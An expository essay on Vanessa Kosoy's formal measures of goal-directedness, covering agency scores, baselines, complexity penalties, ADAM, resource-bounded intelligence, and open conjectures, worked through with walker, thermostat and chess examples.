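A drawback of this limit is that a short program that finds excellent moves by trying every possibility can't score high, however good its moves are. Kosoy has proposed counting computing time as well as program length to deal with such cases. The simplicity-weighted score also depends on the reference machine, because the machine determines which policies are simple. A uniform baseline avoids this, but it depends on how the observer lists the available actions. If the walker could also stand still at each fork, there would be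 3¹⁰ policies, and ten right turns would score 15.8 bits instead of 10.

Kosoy and her co-author Alexander Appel suggest simplicity weights for both the prior and the baseline.

### A rock, a thermostat and a losing chess program

If the observer gives a rock only one possible action, staying where it is, the rock scores 0 under every utility function, because its only possible policy ties with itself. Suppose instead that the observer counts both rolling and staying put as possible actions at each of ten moments, and the utility is the number of moments spent at rest. The rock then scores 10 bits under the uniform baseline and about 3 under a baseline like the crude one above. Yudkowsky discusses a coin that always lands heads, and sees no need to say that the coin wants to land heads, because it is enough to say that it always does. A simplicity-weighted baseline gives a similar result,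 since a policy that takes only a few bits to describe can have only a few bits of agency.

The difference between the baselines is much greater for a policy that responds to what it observes, such as a thermostat. Suppose a thermostat takes ten readings, each equally likely to be "cold" or "warm" regardless of whether the heating was on, and switches the heating on or off after each one. The utility is the number of correct responses, on for cold and off for warm. A policy may take all previous readings into account, so it must specify an action after every possible sequence of readings. There are 2 sequences of length one, 4 of length two, and so on up to 1,024 of length ten, or 2,046 in total. A random policy equals the thermostat only if it responds correctly after every sequence, so the thermostat scores 2,046 bits under the uniform baseline.

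A walker who turns right ten times scores 10 bits, so this result would make the thermostat two hundred times as goal-directed. Most of the thermostat's bits come from responses to sequences that don't occur on any one day. If the random policies can respond only to the latest reading, there are four of them, and the thermostat scores 2 bits. A baseline that puts half its weight on these four policies and spreads the rest uniformly over all policies gives it 3 bits. The thermostat has a goal by any of these scores, in the sense that it does far better by this utility function than by the opposite one, which gives it 0, but it looks like an impressive agent only under the uniform baseline.

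A chess program that plays to lose can have a high agency score, even though it would rank near the bottom on any measure that counts wins. This is because the observer can try the utility function that assigns 1 to a loss and 0 to everything else. The score depends on which opponents the prior includes. Against a strong opponent who always makes the same replies, perhaps 99 of 100 random policies would lose too, so losing on purpose would score log₂(100/99), or about 0.014 bits. If the opponent is also trying to lose, forcing it to win is difficult. If only one random policy in a million manages it, a program that does so scores about 20 bits.

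Someone who considers only games against strong opponents therefore can't distinguish a program that plays to lose from one that moves at random. Both programs lose those games, and their results differ only when losing takes skill, so the score isn't at fault. If the program expects strong opponents, an observer who replaces its prior with one full of weak opponents may find its goal more easily but will get its beliefs wrong.

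### Scoring a program inside the world

All these examples treat the agent as something outside its environment that sends in actions and receives observations. A real program runs on a computer that is part of the world, where people can copy it, simulate it or switch it off. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel defined a version of the score for such programs, as part of a theory they call infra-Bayesian physicalism.

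They score a program's source code G as follows:

g(G) = −log₂ P[ L(G, π) ≤ L(G, G*) ].

Here G* is the policy that the program follows, π is a policy drawn from the baseline, and L(G, π) is the expected loss if the program with source code G behaved as π prescribes. Loss is utility with the sign reversed, so the relevant random policies are those whose loss is no greater than the program's. The formula is otherwise the same as before, but the expected loss is calculated differently.

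Suppose an experimenter simulates the walker's program before the walk starts, and puts a reward on whichever side the program would choose at the first fork. In the usual set-up, an environment can respond only to actions the agent has already taken, so it can't include this experimenter. Kosoy and Appel instead use hypotheses that describe the physical world and the results of computations together. To evaluate a random policy, Kosoy and Appel suppose that the program outputs what that policy prescribes wherever the universe runs the program, including in the experimenter's simulation. A random policy that turns left first would therefore find the reward on the left.

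This requires a test of which programs the universe is running. Roughly, a program is running if one could tell its output from the state of the physical world. In the simplest case, a program outputs either 0 or 1. If the physical world would look exactly the same in both cases, one can't conclude that the program is running. If it would certainly look different, the program is definitely running. In between, the probability that it is running is at least as large as a standard measure of how far apart the distributions over physical states are for the two outputs.

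Kosoy and Appel also need a rule for false memories. Someone could run the walker's program and feed it a record of three left turns that it would never have made. They hold a competitor responsible for its action after a given history only if the universe really computed the earlier steps in that history from the program. Otherwise an agent could not learn from experience, because it would have to act as if its memories might be false.

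The loss can depend on the agent's source code as well as on what happens, which allows goals that refer to the agent itself. Unlike "make Alice happy", the goal "make me happy" means something different for each program that has it.

Because the agent is part of what its hypotheses describe, it can't have a complete description of the world. Kosoy and Appel therefore represent a belief by a set of probability distributions and judge a policy by its largest expected loss over the distributions in the set. They also need such sets to test which programs are running, because with a single distribution the test would count more or less every program as always running.

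The theory only allows a program to have goals whose loss never increases when the universe runs more computations. For a program that cares only about its own experiences, death is then the worst possible outcome, and an additional copy of the program is never bad, whatever that copy goes through. Kosoy and Appel call this odd, since people can imagine worlds they would consider worse than nothing. An observer using the theory could not conclude that anyone would rather die than suffer. In a note she later added to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy reports a "seemingly satisfactory solution" to this problem. She has also renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism.

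The new score has no obvious equivalent of AIXI, because an uncomputable agent has no source code and so g isn't defined for it. Kosoy and Appel expect that, for any finite score, some program can reach it. The program would obtain its own source code by a standard trick called quining, then search through policies until it found one close enough to the best.

Two programs that follow the same policy can now have different scores, and so could be assigned different goals. Kosoy thinks this dependence on the source code may be minor, because the source code is mainly used to locate the agent in the universe. She considers it more important that, when a program can run calculations on a separate computer, its requests now count as actions and the results as observations. Its policy then includes some of what we would call its thoughts. A chess program's policy, for example, would include the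 positions it asks the computer to analyse as well as the moves it makes.

### The simplest policy that does as well

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* returns to the agent outside its environment and replaces the random draw with a search for the simplest competitor. Kosoy calls the result the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM:

g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ].

The minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π by the utility function U, under the simplicity prior of the reference machine M. The first term is the length of the shortest program that could replace the observed system without losing utility. The second term subtracts the description length of the utility function and the machine, so a complicated explanation scores well only if the policy is correspondingly complicated.

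The shortest program has the greatest weight in a simplicity-weighted baseline, so the first term is close to the agency score when that program accounts for most of the probability. The two can differ if many longer programs do equally well, because their probabilities add up. Kosoy also lists two variants based on simplicity priors, and leaves open how closely the three agree. She slightly prefers the version with the minimum because she knows more about its properties.

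By this measure, AIXI has an infinite score because no program matches it. A computable policy's score is limited by its description length, and Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. One exception is a version of AIXI whose dogmatic prior makes it guess 0 forever. A very short program that always guesses 0 does exactly as well under any utility function and any prior, so this version's score is close to zero at best, and an observer would have no grounds for distinguishing it from a stuck machine.

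In the ten-turn example, a walker with ten right turns and a walker with one get nearly the same first term in ADAM, only a few bits, because "always turn right" is among the shortest programs and makes at least as many right turns as any other policy. Mistakes lower the score only when matching good play takes a longer program than matching worse play. In chess, a short program might be enough to match a beginner, while matching a strong player without unlimited computing time takes a much longer one.

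The agency score requires the observer to supply a prior. ADAM searches over machines as well as utility functions, looking for the beliefs and the goal that together best explain the policy. For the coin player who first guesses 2, the search would compare a belief that the coins always land heads with a liking for the number 2, penalizing each by its description length. Because the search also chooses the machine that supplies the prior, changing the machine used to measure description lengths changes the score by at most a constant.

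## Contrived utility functions and the penalty for complexity

To infer a system's goal from agency scores, an observer has to try many utility functions. Without a penalty for complexity, the search always finds one that fits, even for a system that acts at random, because every system scores perfectly under some utility function. ADAM's second term penalizes complicated explanations, and the agency score needs a similar penalty.

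### Every policy is optimal for something

Every policy is optimal for some utility function and some prior, because an observer can always adjust either one to fit the policy. Defining a goal-directed system as one whose policy is optimal in this sense therefore excludes nothing.

For any policy π that never randomises, the *contrived utility function* gives a reward of 1 at every step as long as all the agent's actions so far match π, and 0 from its first deviation onwards. On a scale where a constant reward of 1 is worth 1, an agent that follows π gets a utility of 1 in every environment, since the reward depends only on whether its actions match π. An agent that first deviates after n matching steps gets 1 − γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor, which is about 0.4 if γ = 0.95 and n = 10. No policy can get more than 1, so π is optimal whatever the prior.

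One can instead adjust the prior by giving strange beliefs to an agent with an ordinary goal, such as collecting money. If a walker is certain that money lies along one particular route and that every other turn leads into a bottomless pit, then following that route is the best way to get money, whichever route it is. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors are a milder version of this, since they give some probability to every computable environment.

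Policies that randomise are slightly different. Suppose a walker turns right with probability 0.7 at each of ten forks. The walker's expected utility is a weighted average over all 1,024 routes, so the walker is optimal only if every route has the same expected utility. A constant utility function meets this condition, so the definition still admits the walker, but no utility function can make turning right 70% of the time better than every alternative.

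Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have used constructions like these to argue that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a system wants. Kosoy thinks an observer can infer this from behaviour by penalising more complex explanations.

### The penalised agency score

The *penalised agency score* of a policy π for a utility function U is

net(π, U) = −log₂ P[ EU(π′) ≥ EU(π) ] − K(U).

The first term is the agency score, with π′ drawn from the baseline, and the second is the description length of the utility function. A utility function does well only if it accounts for more bits of achievement than the number of bits needed to describe it.

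The penalty also corrects for testing many utility functions. For a single utility function, the probability of scoring s bits by chance is at most 2⁻ˢ, but an observer who tries a thousand functions is more likely to find a high score by chance. To reach a penalised score of s for U, a policy needs an agency score of at least s + K(U), which happens by chance with probability at most 2⁻ˢ · 2^(−K(U)). The weights 2^(−K(U)) sum to at most 1 over all utility functions, so the probability that a random policy reaches a penalised score of s for at least one utility function is at most 2⁻ˢ. For a penalised score of 10 bits, this probability is at most 1 in 1,024, even if the observer searches every possible utility function.

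In 2022, Kosoy proposed a protocol in which an AI system would identify the people who could have prevented its creation, infer their utility functions and act on them. Summaries of the proposal by others give the probability of each candidate utility function as proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / P[ EU(π′) ≥ EU(π) ].

This weight is 2 raised to the power of the penalised agency score. The agency score contributes the factor 1/P, and the complexity penalty contributes the numerator, 2^−K(U). Each additional bit of net score doubles a candidate's weight. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives probabilities. The logarithm of that sum, extended to cover priors as well as utility functions, is essentially one of the variants of ADAM that *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists.

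The formula resembles Bayes' rule, with 2^(−K(U)) as the prior probability of a goal. But where Bayes' rule would use the probability that an agent with that goal behaves as observed, the formula uses 1/P, which measures how rarely random policies do as well. Calculating a true posterior probability requires a model of how agents with a given goal behave, including their mistakes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes an approach by Orseau and colleagues that includes such a model. They assume that an agent takes the best action except for an occasional random one, combine this with a simplicity prior over utility functions, and calculate the probability that a system is an agent and not just a device.

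The penalty must also cover the prior. Otherwise an observer could choose a simple goal and encode the observed behaviour in the prior. ADAM does this by penalizing the complexity of the reference machine as well. A machine with a dogmatic prior receives about the same penalty as a contrived utility function, because its description has to include the policy it enforces.

Kosoy's first definition, in a note from 2020, penalized the prior differently. The penalty was roughly the expected extra log loss of someone who predicts with the agent's prior when the simplicity prior is correct. Kosoy held that this would stop anyone from encoding the policy in the prior, but the penalty seems too small. Suppose a prior gives the simplicity prior a weight of 1/1000 and puts the rest on a trap that punishes any deviation from a chosen policy. This prior gives every observation at least a thousandth of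 the probability that the simplicity prior gives it, so the extra loss is at most log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. The same limit applies even if the policy takes a thousand bits to describe. If that policy earns slightly more than the threshold in ordinary environments, it could get a high score without any skill. Penalizing the machine's description length prevents this.

### Ten turns again

A walker takes the route right, right, left, right, left, left, left, right, left, right. The simplest contrived utility function gives 1 to this route and 0 to all others. Only one route in 1,024 does as well, so the agency score is 10 bits. The route has no obvious pattern, so the shortest way to specify it is probably to list the turns, which takes about 10 bits if we ignore the fixed overhead. Subtracting this from the agency score leaves a net score of about zero. If the utility function is instead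 the number of right turns, the walker's five out of ten give an agency score of 0.68 bits. If that function takes 4 bits to describe, the net score is −3.32, so the observer has no reason to ascribe either goal to the walker.

Suppose a walker turns right at every fork except the fourth. The utility function that counts right turns gives an agency score of 6.54 bits and a net score of 2.54. The contrived function again scores 10 bits, but "right except at the fourth fork" is shorter than a list of ten arbitrary turns. If it takes 8 bits to describe, the net score is 2. The weights are 2^2.54 ≈ 5.8 and 2² = 4. With no other candidates, the observer would assign 59% probability to the goal of turning right and 41% to the goal of taking exactly this route.

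If the walker likes right turns, the left turn at the fourth fork was a mistake, and someone acting on the walker's behalf should correct it, but if the walker wanted exactly this route, there was nothing to correct. An AI system that infers contrived utility functions would therefore treat people's errors as preferences and reproduce them.

The result depends heavily on the assumed complexity penalties. If the penalty for the exact route is 7 bits instead of 8, its net score rises to 3 and it becomes the more probable goal, at 58%. The two goals tie at a penalty of about 7.5 bits. No program computes K, and changing the reference machine could change either penalty by far more than half a bit. When a commenter on the 2022 proposal asked how a physical computer could use such a formula, the reply was that the system would have to make increasingly well-informed guesses about the quantities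 it couldn't calculate. Guesses may be good enough when two candidates are hundreds of bits apart, but they can't settle a comparison this close.

If the walker turns right ten times out of ten, the observer cannot separate the two goals by their scores. "Always right" is about as short to describe as "number of right turns", and the walker gets 10 bits under both. The functions differ only on routes the walker didn't take. A route with one left turn is as bad as a route with ten under the contrived function, "always right", but nearly as good as a route with none under "number of right turns".

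The penalty also lowers the weight of complicated goals that a system really has. Another commenter compared two goals a person might have. One is happiness as measured by certain chemical states in the brain. The other is happiness as the person would understand it after much more thought, which would rule out keeping everyone's brain in a vat. The first is probably simpler to describe, so it gets more weight if ordinary human behaviour serves both about equally well. If their descriptions differed by 50 bits, it would get about 10¹⁵ times as much.

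This worry is serious, but it assumes that the two goals fit equally well. The person's policy includes what they would do if someone offered to put them in a vat. If they would refuse, only the second goal explains the refusal. The complexity penalty is fixed, but each situation in which the two goals require different actions can widen the gap between their agency scores. A complicated goal can therefore score higher overall if it makes enough difference to what the person would do. An observer who knows only a short stretch of the person's ordinary life would not have this evidence.

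### A thousand turns and the imitation objection

A reader of a summary of the 2022 proposal raised a stronger objection. If the baseline is uniform over sequences of actions, and a person takes more actions than the number of bits needed to specify their brain, then the best candidate for their utility function would be one that gives 1 for acting exactly like a copy of that brain and 0 for anything else.

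Suppose the walker follows a 200-bit program through 1,000 forks and turns right at 900 of them. Under the uniform baseline, only one route in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ matches the walker's, so the contrived function scores 1,000 bits. Its complexity penalty is about 200 bits, because a program that computes it only has to run the walker's program and compare the output with a given route. Its net score is about 800 bits.

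If the utility function is the number of right turns, the observer counts the routes with at least 900 right turns. There are about 2^464.6 of them, so the agency score is about 535 bits. Subtracting 4 bits for the description leaves a net score of about 531. The contrived function's net score is about 270 bits higher, so its weight is about 10⁸⁰ times larger. No plausible error in the assumed description lengths could reverse this.

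The contrived function scores higher because the walker's mistakes follow a rule. If the 100 left turns had no pattern, specifying them would take more than 464 bits, since there are about 2^464.4 ways to choose 100 forks out of 1,000. The contrived function's net score would then be somewhat less than 536 bits, close to the other candidate's. Any pattern in the mistakes shortens the description of the contrived function without changing the score of the function that favours right turns. People make systematic errors, which a uniform baseline would tend to treat as things they want. The high net score rules out that the walker chose the turns by tossing a fair coin, but a pattern in the turns doesn't prove that they had a purpose.

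One reply to the objection claimed that the problem is even worse, and that showing this requires no assumption about the length of the record. If there are N possible actions at each step, specifying one more action adds one symbol to the description of the utility function and divides the probability of a match by N. The reply concluded that the weight grows without limit whenever N is greater than 2. But a symbol that can take N values adds log₂ N bits to the description, which equals the contrived function's gain in agency score. With four possible actions at each of ten forks, a patternless route scores 20 bits and takes 20 bits to describe. The contrived function has a net gain only when a program can produce the actions in fewer bits than a list of them would take, so the objector's original condition was right.

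The same reply proposed solving the problem with the simplicity-weighted baseline that Kosoy and Appel had suggested in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. With this baseline, the contrived function can't gain from a long record, because a policy whose shortest program has k bits can't score more than k bits by any utility function. The contrived function's complexity penalty is also about k bits. If a program much shorter than k bits could compute the function, a little extra code could recover the policy by trying the possible actions after each history and keeping the one that the function rewards. Subtracting the penalty therefore leaves at most a small constant.

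For the walker, k is 200, so the contrived function scores at most 200 bits and its complexity penalty is about 200 bits. Its net score is therefore about zero or less, even if the walk goes on for a million forks. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* makes the corresponding argument for ADAM and reaches the same result.

However, the crude simplicity-weighted baseline with four simple policies also limits the score for the other candidate, right turns, to 3 bits, because the policy "always turn right" does better than the walker.

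| Utility function | Cost | Net score, uniform baseline | Net score, simplicity-weighted baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly this route | about 200 | about 800 | about 0 |
| Number of right turns | 4 | about 531 | at most −1 |

With the new baseline, the observer no longer concludes that the walker wanted this exact route, but has no reason to reach the correct conclusion, that the walker wanted to turn right. The reply depended on the assumption that a simple utility function would score almost as well as the contrived one, because only policies too complicated to be likely would do better than the observed one. This assumption fails for the walker, whose policy takes 200 bits to specify and does worse than a program of a few bits.

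Whether this is a defect depends on what one expects of the measure. By its standard, the walker's 200 bits contribute nothing to turning right, and a walker who ignored them all would do better. Similarly, a person on an elaborate but ineffective diet would do better with something much simpler, yet most of us would say that this person wants to lose weight.

### Can a reward function always imitate the policy?

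In a comment on Kosoy's 2020 note, a critic argued that no complexity penalty could separate goal-directed systems from others. In this argument, the contrived reward function is a wrapper, meaning code that calls another program and adds little of its own. It runs the policy's program, compares the result with what the agent did, and gives a reward if they match. Any deterministic policy is therefore optimal for a reward function only slightly longer than the policy itself. The critic asked whether Kosoy was content to let this small extra length distinguish goal-directed policies from the rest.

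Kosoy replied that the overhead is very large by her standard. In a highly goal-directed system, the policy must be much more complicated than the utility function that explains it. With the wrapper, the two are about equally complicated, so the score is about zero. She would count the explanation as good only if the overhead were strongly negative.

The critic then argued that the policy could never be much more complicated than the reward function. One can read off the policy from the reward function, so any way of shortening the reward function would also shorten the policy. Kosoy agreed that this was true of the wrapper, but said that other reward functions can be much simpler than the policy.

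This answers the critic's argument. Shortening the wrapper also shortens the policy, because the wrapper contains the policy. The rules of chess define winning but don't contain a strong player's moves, so a short description of winning doesn't automatically provide a short description of the player. It also doesn't matter that a wrapper exists for every policy, because the observer takes the best explanation available and the wrapper is always a poor one.

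Kosoy's reply also depends on her second claim, that some policies are much more complicated than the goals they serve. The critic could have made a better argument against this claim. A short description of a goal gives a short description of the best way to achieve it, because a program can find the best policy by exhaustive search. If the prior over opponents is computable and a game of chess has a maximum length, a program can list all possible policies, calculate the expected utility of each and follow the best. The program's length is K(U), plus the description length of the prior, plus a constant for the search procedure.

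A program that combines the utility function U, a prior and a search for the best policy does at least as well as any other policy, so with a simplicity-weighted baseline every policy's agency score is at most the program's length. Subtracting K(U), the length of the shortest description of U, leaves at most the length of the prior and the search procedure. If "win at chess" takes 1,000 bits to describe and the other two parts together take 200, no chess player can have a net score above 200, however good or complicated its play. If the penalty counts only description length and the prior is computable, it would therefore rule out nearly all goals along with the contrived ones.

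Kosoy had seen this difficulty before the critic wrote. She observes in her note that "the optimal policy for this utility function and this prior" is a description of the policy, and hardly longer than the descriptions of the utility function and the prior. She first concluded that a measure based on description length alone could not work, but later corrected this. The simplicity prior has a short definition but is uncomputable, so no program can carry out the search exactly, and the limit of 200 bits in the chess example no longer applies. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she reports that, with the simplicity prior, the penalised score of computable policies can exceed any given number.

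Her reply to the critic didn't depend on this correction, because the measure in the 2020 note also counted computing time and memory. A short program can play chess by trying every possible game, but this would take an astronomical amount of time. When time counts towards complexity, the brevity of that program no longer keeps a skilled player's complexity low, and the player can be far more complex than the goal of winning.

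## Charging for computation as well as description length

If the baseline is weighted by simplicity, the prior is computable, and complexity is measured only by description length, no agency score can exceed roughly the length of a routine that searches for the best policy. A program that runs this search also has to describe the goal and the prior, but the score subtracts the lengths of those descriptions.

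A search routine is short, perhaps 50 bits, so every chess player, from a careful beginner to a perfect one, would score between 0 and 50 bits. Changing the reference machine can shift description lengths by more than that, so the differences between players would mean nothing. Kosoy therefore wanted a measure that can grow without limit, because a constant shift matters less as scores increase.

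In her 2020 note, she obtained one by penalizing a policy for both the length of its program and the computing resources it uses.

### Five resources and their prices

Kosoy describes a policy in three layers. The policy itself is an automaton, a machine with a finite number of internal states that reads an observation, chooses an action, possibly at random, and moves to its next state. A circuit of logic gates computes each step. A program run on the reference machine outputs the circuit.

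| Resource | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Description | Length of the program |
| Computation time | Number of gates in the circuit |
| Computation space | Depth of the circuit, or the number of bits needed to store the automaton's state, whichever is greater |
| Precomputation time | How long the program takes to write the circuit |
| Precomputation space | How much memory the program needs to do so |

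In machine-learning terms, precomputation is the cost of training a system and computation is the cost of running it afterwards. The *resource cost* C is a weighted sum:

C = description + p₁ · log₂(computation time) + p₂ · (computation space) + p₃ · log₂(precomputation time) + p₄ · (precomputation space).

The weights p₁ to p₄ determine how many bits each resource adds to C. Any of them can be zero, and if all are, C is just description length. Kosoy doesn't recommend particular weights, so her definition describes a family of measures.

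The times enter as logarithms so that searching for an answer adds about as much to a program's total as storing it. Suppose a policy has to open a lock with a 20-bit code. Storing the code makes the program 20 bits longer. Trying every code takes about a million attempts, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. If the logarithm has a weight of 1, the two programs have roughly the same total. If the million attempts counted in full, no program would ever save bits by searching.

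The complexity of a utility function or an environment also includes the computation it requires. The program for a utility function outputs a discount factor, a circuit that updates a record of the history after each step, and a circuit that reads the reward off this record. The two circuits can share parts, so the same work is counted only once. For environments, Kosoy defines a standard prior ζ₀, which gives each finite-state environment a probability proportional to 2^−C, where C is its complexity. This prior resembles the simplicity prior, except that an environment also loses weight if it takes a lot of computation to simulate.

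### Goal-directed intelligence

A policy π has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least g if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ with EU(π′) ≥ EU(π) satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g.

Anything that does as well as π, including π itself, must therefore cost at least g bits more than the explanation of π, which consists of a goal and a prior. Kosoy notes that for a fixed U and ζ, g is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power, with policies as the outcomes and 2^−C as the measure on them.

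The term D(ζ₀‖ζ) is the penalty for the agent's prior, based on the expected extra log loss, or Kullback–Leibler divergence. A reader asked Kosoy whether this would be infinite for any agent that rules something out. She replied that she treats both priors as probability distributions over the same set of possible environments and takes the smallest divergence between two such distributions. An agent that is certain it is playing chess still gets an infinite penalty, because ζ₀ allows for other worlds. But if the agent assigns probability 1/8 to ζ₀ and 7/8 to chess, the penalty is at most log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

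Unlike a contrived utility function, an ordinary goal can give a high score, because checking whether someone has achieved it may take much less computation than achieving it.

### A game with short rules

Suppose a game like chess has 32 legal moves in every position and ends after 80 moves. The rules take 1,000 bits to describe, a model of the opponent and a search routine together take another 200 bits, and judging a position takes 2²⁰ steps. Precomputation time has a weight of 1 and the other weights are zero. A policy can't avoid the charge for computation by using an enormous circuit, because the program has to write the circuit out, which takes precomputation time.

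The utility function, winning, takes 1,020 bits to describe and the prior takes 3, so the whole explanation takes 1,023. There are 32⁸⁰ = 2⁴⁰⁰ ways the game can go, so a program that examines them all needs about 2⁴²⁰ steps. Faster programs look only a few moves ahead and then estimate who is winning, using a rule that takes, say, another 100 bits to describe.

| Competitor | Description | Time charge | Resource cost | Highest score for a policy it can match |
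|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches to the end of the game | 1,200 | 420 | 1,620 | 597 |
| Looks ten moves ahead | 1,300 | 70 | 1,370 | 347 |
| Looks four moves ahead | 1,300 | 40 | 1,340 | 317 |

If the measure ignored computation time, the program that searches to the end of the game would limit every player's score to 197 bits. Counting time raises the limit to 597 bits and makes it grow with the game's difficulty, by 5 bits for every extra move.

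The logarithm compresses differences in skill. Looking ten moves ahead takes about a billion times as long as looking four moves ahead, but it adds only 30 bits to the score. Giving the logarithm more weight would widen the gap. Doubling its weight would raise the limit for a perfect player from 597 to 997.

Kosoy claims, without proof, that raising the penalties on computation never lowers a policy's intelligence by more than a constant, so an agent that is very intelligent under low penalties is still very intelligent under high ones. The claim looks least secure for goals that take a lot of computation to evaluate, because higher penalties also raise C(U).

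All these limits depend on the assumption that nobody knows a way to play with less computation. Nim, a game in which players take counters from heaps, also has short rules, but a simple calculation with binary digits gives perfect play. A perfect Nim player would therefore have a low score, even if a novice might have to think for a long time. Whether a skilled player of another game scores highly depends on whether a similar shortcut exists, which nobody knows for most interesting games.

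Complexity theory suggests that shortcuts are rare. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that an environment with hidden states can be easy to simulate while finding a nearly optimal policy for it is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Most researchers believe that some of these problems take exponential time. But this hardness result applies to environments in general, and Kosoy mentions exceptions in which the best policy is easy to find although the environment is hard to simulate.

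### Perfect goal-directedness and unlimited computation

Kosoy calls a policy *perfectly goal-directed* if g is infinite, meaning that no finite automaton does as well under the chosen utility function and prior. Such a policy must be optimal, because if a better one existed, some finite automaton would approximate it closely enough to outperform the original policy. But an optimal policy need not be perfectly goal-directed. In the 80-move game, a finite table can list the best reply to every possible sequence of moves, so even an optimal player has a finite score. The score can be infinite only if decisions keep affecting utility indefinitely.

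In the *unbounded* version of Kosoy's definition, ζ₀ is the original simplicity prior and K replaces C:

K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g.

In this version, the length of a search routine no longer limits the score, because ζ₀ is uncomputable. Each environment in the mixture is computable, but its weight depends on which programs produce it. Finding those programs requires knowing which programs eventually produce an output and which run forever.

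A program can contain some information about which programs halt. The usual way is to store the first n digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. To use them, one runs all programs in parallel and adds up the weights of those that have halted. Once the total reaches the number given by the stored digits, no other program of up to n bits will ever halt. No program much shorter than n bits can produce those digits, so a better approximation of the prior needs a longer program, and no program of fixed length matches the best possible policy.

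A policy that is perfectly goal-directed in the unbounded sense must be uncomputable, because a program can reproduce any computable policy exactly. Such a policy is also perfectly goal-directed in the bounded sense, whatever the penalties on computation and description length, because finite automata are computable.

The unbounded version does not work well for ordinary agents. A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considered a program that approximates AIXI for some utility function U, and does so more closely as a setting n increases. The program's length is K(U) plus a constant plus the description length of n. A huge n can have a very short description, such as "a tower of ten powers of two", so any policy that this program can match scores at most the constant plus those few bits. The reader presented the argument as heuristic because it assumes that a larger n never makes the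 approximation worse.

Kosoy agreed that the point was important and said it is why she regards the unbounded measure as a toy model. To score 1,000 bits in it, a policy has to outperform every program up to 1,000 bits longer than the description of its goal, including programs that would take longer to run than the universe will last. No human or machine is likely to do this. She expects a realistic measure to penalize computation, either through the resource cost or through something derived from a *frugal universal prior*, a hoped-for simplicity prior under which finding good policies would be feasible.

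### How far the reference machine can move the score

Unlike Legg and Hutter's measure, goal-directed intelligence changes by at most a constant between reference machines, according to Kosoy.

ADAM's score is the description length of the shortest competitor minus the description length of a goal and a machine. If switching reference machines changes every description length by at most c bits, it changes a finite score by at most 2c bits and leaves an infinite score infinite.

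The 2020 definition has a third term, the divergence from ζ₀, which depends on the reference machine. If an agent's prior underweights environments that are improbable under one machine, the penalty on that machine is small. Another machine can give the same environments 2^c times as much weight, and the penalty can rise by a similar factor. Kosoy asserts the constant bound for the unbounded version of this definition without deriving it, and the subtraction that works for ADAM is not enough to bound this term.

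The charge for precomputation time can depend on the choice of universal machine, because one machine may emulate another more slowly by more than a constant factor. If emulation squares the running time, it doubles the logarithm. The perfect player's time charge in the invented game would then rise from 420 bits to 840, which has the same effect as doubling the weight on that charge. Computation time doesn't have this problem because it counts the gates in a circuit, which are the same whichever machine produced the circuit.

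Whether a constant shift matters depends on how large the scores are. If the constant is 300 bits, in line with Kolmogorov's expectation, an ADAM score could shift by up to 600 bits. In the invented game, that shift would be as large as the perfect player's whole score, so we could not tell from the score whether the player was skilled, and any score for a thermostat would be meaningless.

More complex agents can have higher scores, but the logarithm keeps them lower than one might expect. Suppose a 20,000-bit program trains a neural network through self-play, using 10²⁵ operations. With the same charges as in the game, the total for the network is at most 20,083 bits, even if it has billions of parameters, because the short program produces all of them. The network's score must be below that limit, and if it is anywhere near it, a shift of 600 bits would be tolerable. A network trained on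 recorded text could have a higher limit, because the program would have to contain the text or some means of generating it.

These figures are only upper limits, and Kosoy doesn't calculate a score for any actual agent. The shift may also differ between agents, so it may not cancel out when an observer compares two of them. Small differences between scores are therefore weak evidence of which agent is more goal-directed.

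### What is known about the measure

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy lists some properties of ADAM that she considers easy to check, including that computable policies can have arbitrarily high scores, close to their own description length. She writes that she knows little else about it. Most of the other questions come from a list of problems she published in 2020.

Kosoy conjectures that intelligence is rare. A short program with access to random coin tosses can produce a very complicated policy by filling in a huge table at random, but the conjecture is that this almost never produces a goal-directed one. In the 2023 version of the conjecture, the average score of the policies that a randomised program generates is at most about the program's description length. A 100-bit program would on average produce policies with scores of about 100 bits or less, even if each policy took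 a million bits to write down.

The conjecture is easier to prove for one of the variants of ADAM, which replaces the shortest competitor in the agency score with a simplicity-weighted baseline. A policy drawn from the baseline has a penalised score of s or more with probability at most 2⁻ˢ. If the baseline includes every randomised generator, weighted by simplicity, a generator of k bits makes up at least about 2⁻ᵏ of it. The probability that this generator produces a score of k + s or more is therefore at most about 2⁻ˢ, and its average score is at most about k plus one or two bits. This does not prove the conjecture for ADAM itself, whose scores can be higher. Another of Kosoy's open problems is whether the two scores ever differ by more than a constant.

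A second problem is to find a *hierarchy theorem*, which would show how finely intelligence is graded. Kosoy asks for a slowly growing function f such that, for every n, some policy has a score between n and f(n). High scores exist, but there might be long gaps between them. In that case, most small improvements to an agent would leave its score unchanged, and an occasional one would raise it by a large amount.

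It isn't clear whether policies with few internal states can have high scores. Specifying an automaton with n states takes on the order of n log n bits. An automaton with 1,000 states, two observations and two actions takes about 22,000 bits to specify, and its ADAM score can't be much higher than that. Kosoy asks whether the scores of some n-state policies grow at least in proportion to n.

One reader thought the limit must be much lower, because a competitor could try all automata up to some size n and imitate the one that performs best. The competitor would need to know only n, which takes very few bits to describe. Kosoy replied that this competitor can't exist, because measuring performance requires the uncomputable simplicity prior. In the bounded version, ζ₀ is computable if precomputation time is penalized, so such a search would be possible. But there are about 2^(n log n) automata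 to try, so with a penalty of 1 the search would add about n log n bits, roughly as many as it takes to write the automaton down.

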